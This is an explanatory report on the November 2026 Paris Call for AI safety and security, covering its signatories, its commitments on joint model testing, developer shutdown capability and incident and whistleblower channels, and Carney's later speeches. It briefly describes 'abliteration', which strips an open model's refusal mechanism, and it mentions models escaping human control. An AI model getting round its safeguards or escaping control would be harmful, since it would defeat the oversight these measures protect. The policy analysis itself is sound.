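Macron's main initiative was a meeting on Monday 9 November of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some at the Élysée and many by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) also lists Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and representatives of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It lists nobody from China.

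The meeting produced a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It credits earlier work by the G7 at Hiroshima and Évian, the Seoul summit, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control, which France had not signed in September. The list omits Carney's call at Saint-Pierre and his technology stability body, although Canada signed the declaration. According to the text, no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone. Guo had said nearly the same thing in September, so disagreement with that principle probably had little to do with China's absence.

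The signatories made three main commitments.

#### Testing models in the same way

The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The text gives a role to the existing network of institutes that test models jointly. China is not part of that network.

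The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The repository could hold stress-test results and methods for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

A standard format would let researchers work out why test results differ. Suppose a Canadian team finds that a model complies with 10% of malicious requests and a French team finds 40%. The French team may have used harder questions or tried each one more times, or the company may have changed the model between the tests. If both teams publish their questions and the number of attempts, a third team can repeat the tests and find out.

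The word "non-sensitive" weakens the declaration. If a tester finds that a model can help somebody make a nerve agent, that is the kind of finding other governments most need, but also the kind the tester has the best reason to keep out of a public repository. The full text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), does not specify who decides what is sensitive or when the framework or the repository should exist.

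#### Who is responsible

Under the second commitment, everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, with checks by independent third parties.

This required little in Canada, where no authority had set standards for frontier models, and more in France, which already had an authority and a law through the EU. But the text also covers standards that an authority has "recognized", so Canada could adopt the EU's code of practice for these models instead of writing its own.

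Developers made several promises of their own:

- They will disclose what their models can do, their limits and their known risks.
- They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and when only their own staff use them.

The last promise addresses accidents like those of the summer, because it covers models the public can't yet use. "Within their control" is an important limit, though, because Mistral and some other signatories release open models that other people run on their own computers.

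The developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", in which someone finds and removes the part of an open model's internal workings that makes it refuse harmful requests. They promised no specific remedy, and they wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research. Governments recognised that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country, but they did not commit to passing such laws.

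#### Warnings

The third commitment, to share information and early warnings, comes closest to the incident sharing that the four countries could most easily manage. It covers serious cyber incidents, loss of control and other signs that serious harm may be coming, so the signatories could report near misses, which many national laws don't require.

But the wording gets weaker as the proposals get more specific. The text calls rapid alert systems "essential", then only recognises "the value of" strengthening existing reporting, and last mentions exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism would help". The United States and China had by then agreed to set up an incident channel. The governments' firmest promise was to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds, without fear of retaliation. These channels could be very useful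 to a government that cannot inspect a laboratory, because an engineer who knew about a concealed accident there could report it.

### Who signed, and did it matter?

The Canadian government listed the signatories at launch in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026):

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
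| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn, Black Forest Labs |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |

The declaration stayed open to others, and Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom may have joined almost at once. Government.nl's list of 10 November includes them, which would make nine states, but omits Sakana AI and the civil society groups. Those nine are exactly the countries whose leaders attended, so the three may have signed late, or a Dutch official may have used the list of participants by mistake. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six states that evening, so six is the safer number.

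The published texts differ too. In the French and Dutch versions, the participants call for quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version leaves out verification. The omission could matter because verification is the hardest part of any agreement on AI, but Carney's office may simply have posted an earlier draft.

Neither list of states includes the United States or China. Bessent's presence shows that the American government was willing to listen, and he was a sensible choice because he had proposed the alert system to the Chinese. Macron said afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all" on the three priorities, which is an overstatement if "all" includes the American government.

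The companies' signatures partly make up for this. OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models, and they accepted commitments that their own government had not. But Google and Meta did not sign, Stanciuc reported, and no Chinese developer is on either list. A company that signed also has a reason to interpret the rules narrowly if a competitor ignores them.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call was too weak. It is right about the text, which contains no penalties and sets no shared level of risk at which a developer would have to stop. But the declaration could help spread the testing and reporting that EU law already requires to countries without such a law, including Canada.

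That week, the Élysée published a separate charter on making AI safer for children, the *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), dated 10 November.

### Carney in Phnom Penh and Shenzhen

Carney returned to the idea of four leading countries on Sunday 15 November, at a summit of French-speaking countries in Phnom Penh, Cambodia. At a technology event there, he said Canada was one of the four countries able to develop the most advanced AI (Robertson, 2026, *Carney invite les pays francophones à s'associer au Canada*). He credited decades of Canadian talent for this.

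Carney was speaking French, and *l'un des quatre pays* (one of the four countries) strongly suggests that there are only four. This makes it more likely that he had meant "only four" at Saint-Pierre as well. In September he had used the claim as a reason for the four countries to cooperate, but in Phnom Penh he used it to promote investment in Canada. He called Canada one of the best places in the world to invest and invited partners from French-speaking Europe, Africa and Asia. Robertson does not report that Carney named the other three countries or proposed working with them.

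Three days later, Carney told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance of AI was an "enormous risk". He had met Xi the day before. Euronews summarised the dangers he cited as economic, biological and democratic, along with a threat to human dignity. His concerns now went well beyond access to American models, which had worried him in June.

Carney reportedly proposed that governments monitor AI and share the lessons of incidents. Sharing lessons is easier than sharing warnings, because it can wait until the danger has passed and investigators know what happened. After a serious plane crash, for example, the authorities investigate and publish their findings so that airlines elsewhere can learn from them. Sharing lessons would be a useful first job for a technology stability body, and China might accept it because a report written months later can omit a company's secrets.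 But lessons would come too late to help anyone a dangerous model is already attacking, so governments would still need an alert system.

### Europe's own AI

By December, Macron was again concentrating on independence. On the 2nd, the day he held a dinner for a technology summit, the Élysée announced EFAI, a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI (*L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The same day it published another "Paris call", on European technological and industrial leadership, which is easy to confuse with the one on safety.

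If EFAI helps a European company build models as good as the American and Chinese ones, France will have a much stronger claim to a place among the leaders. It will also have more to lose from rules that slow its own developers.
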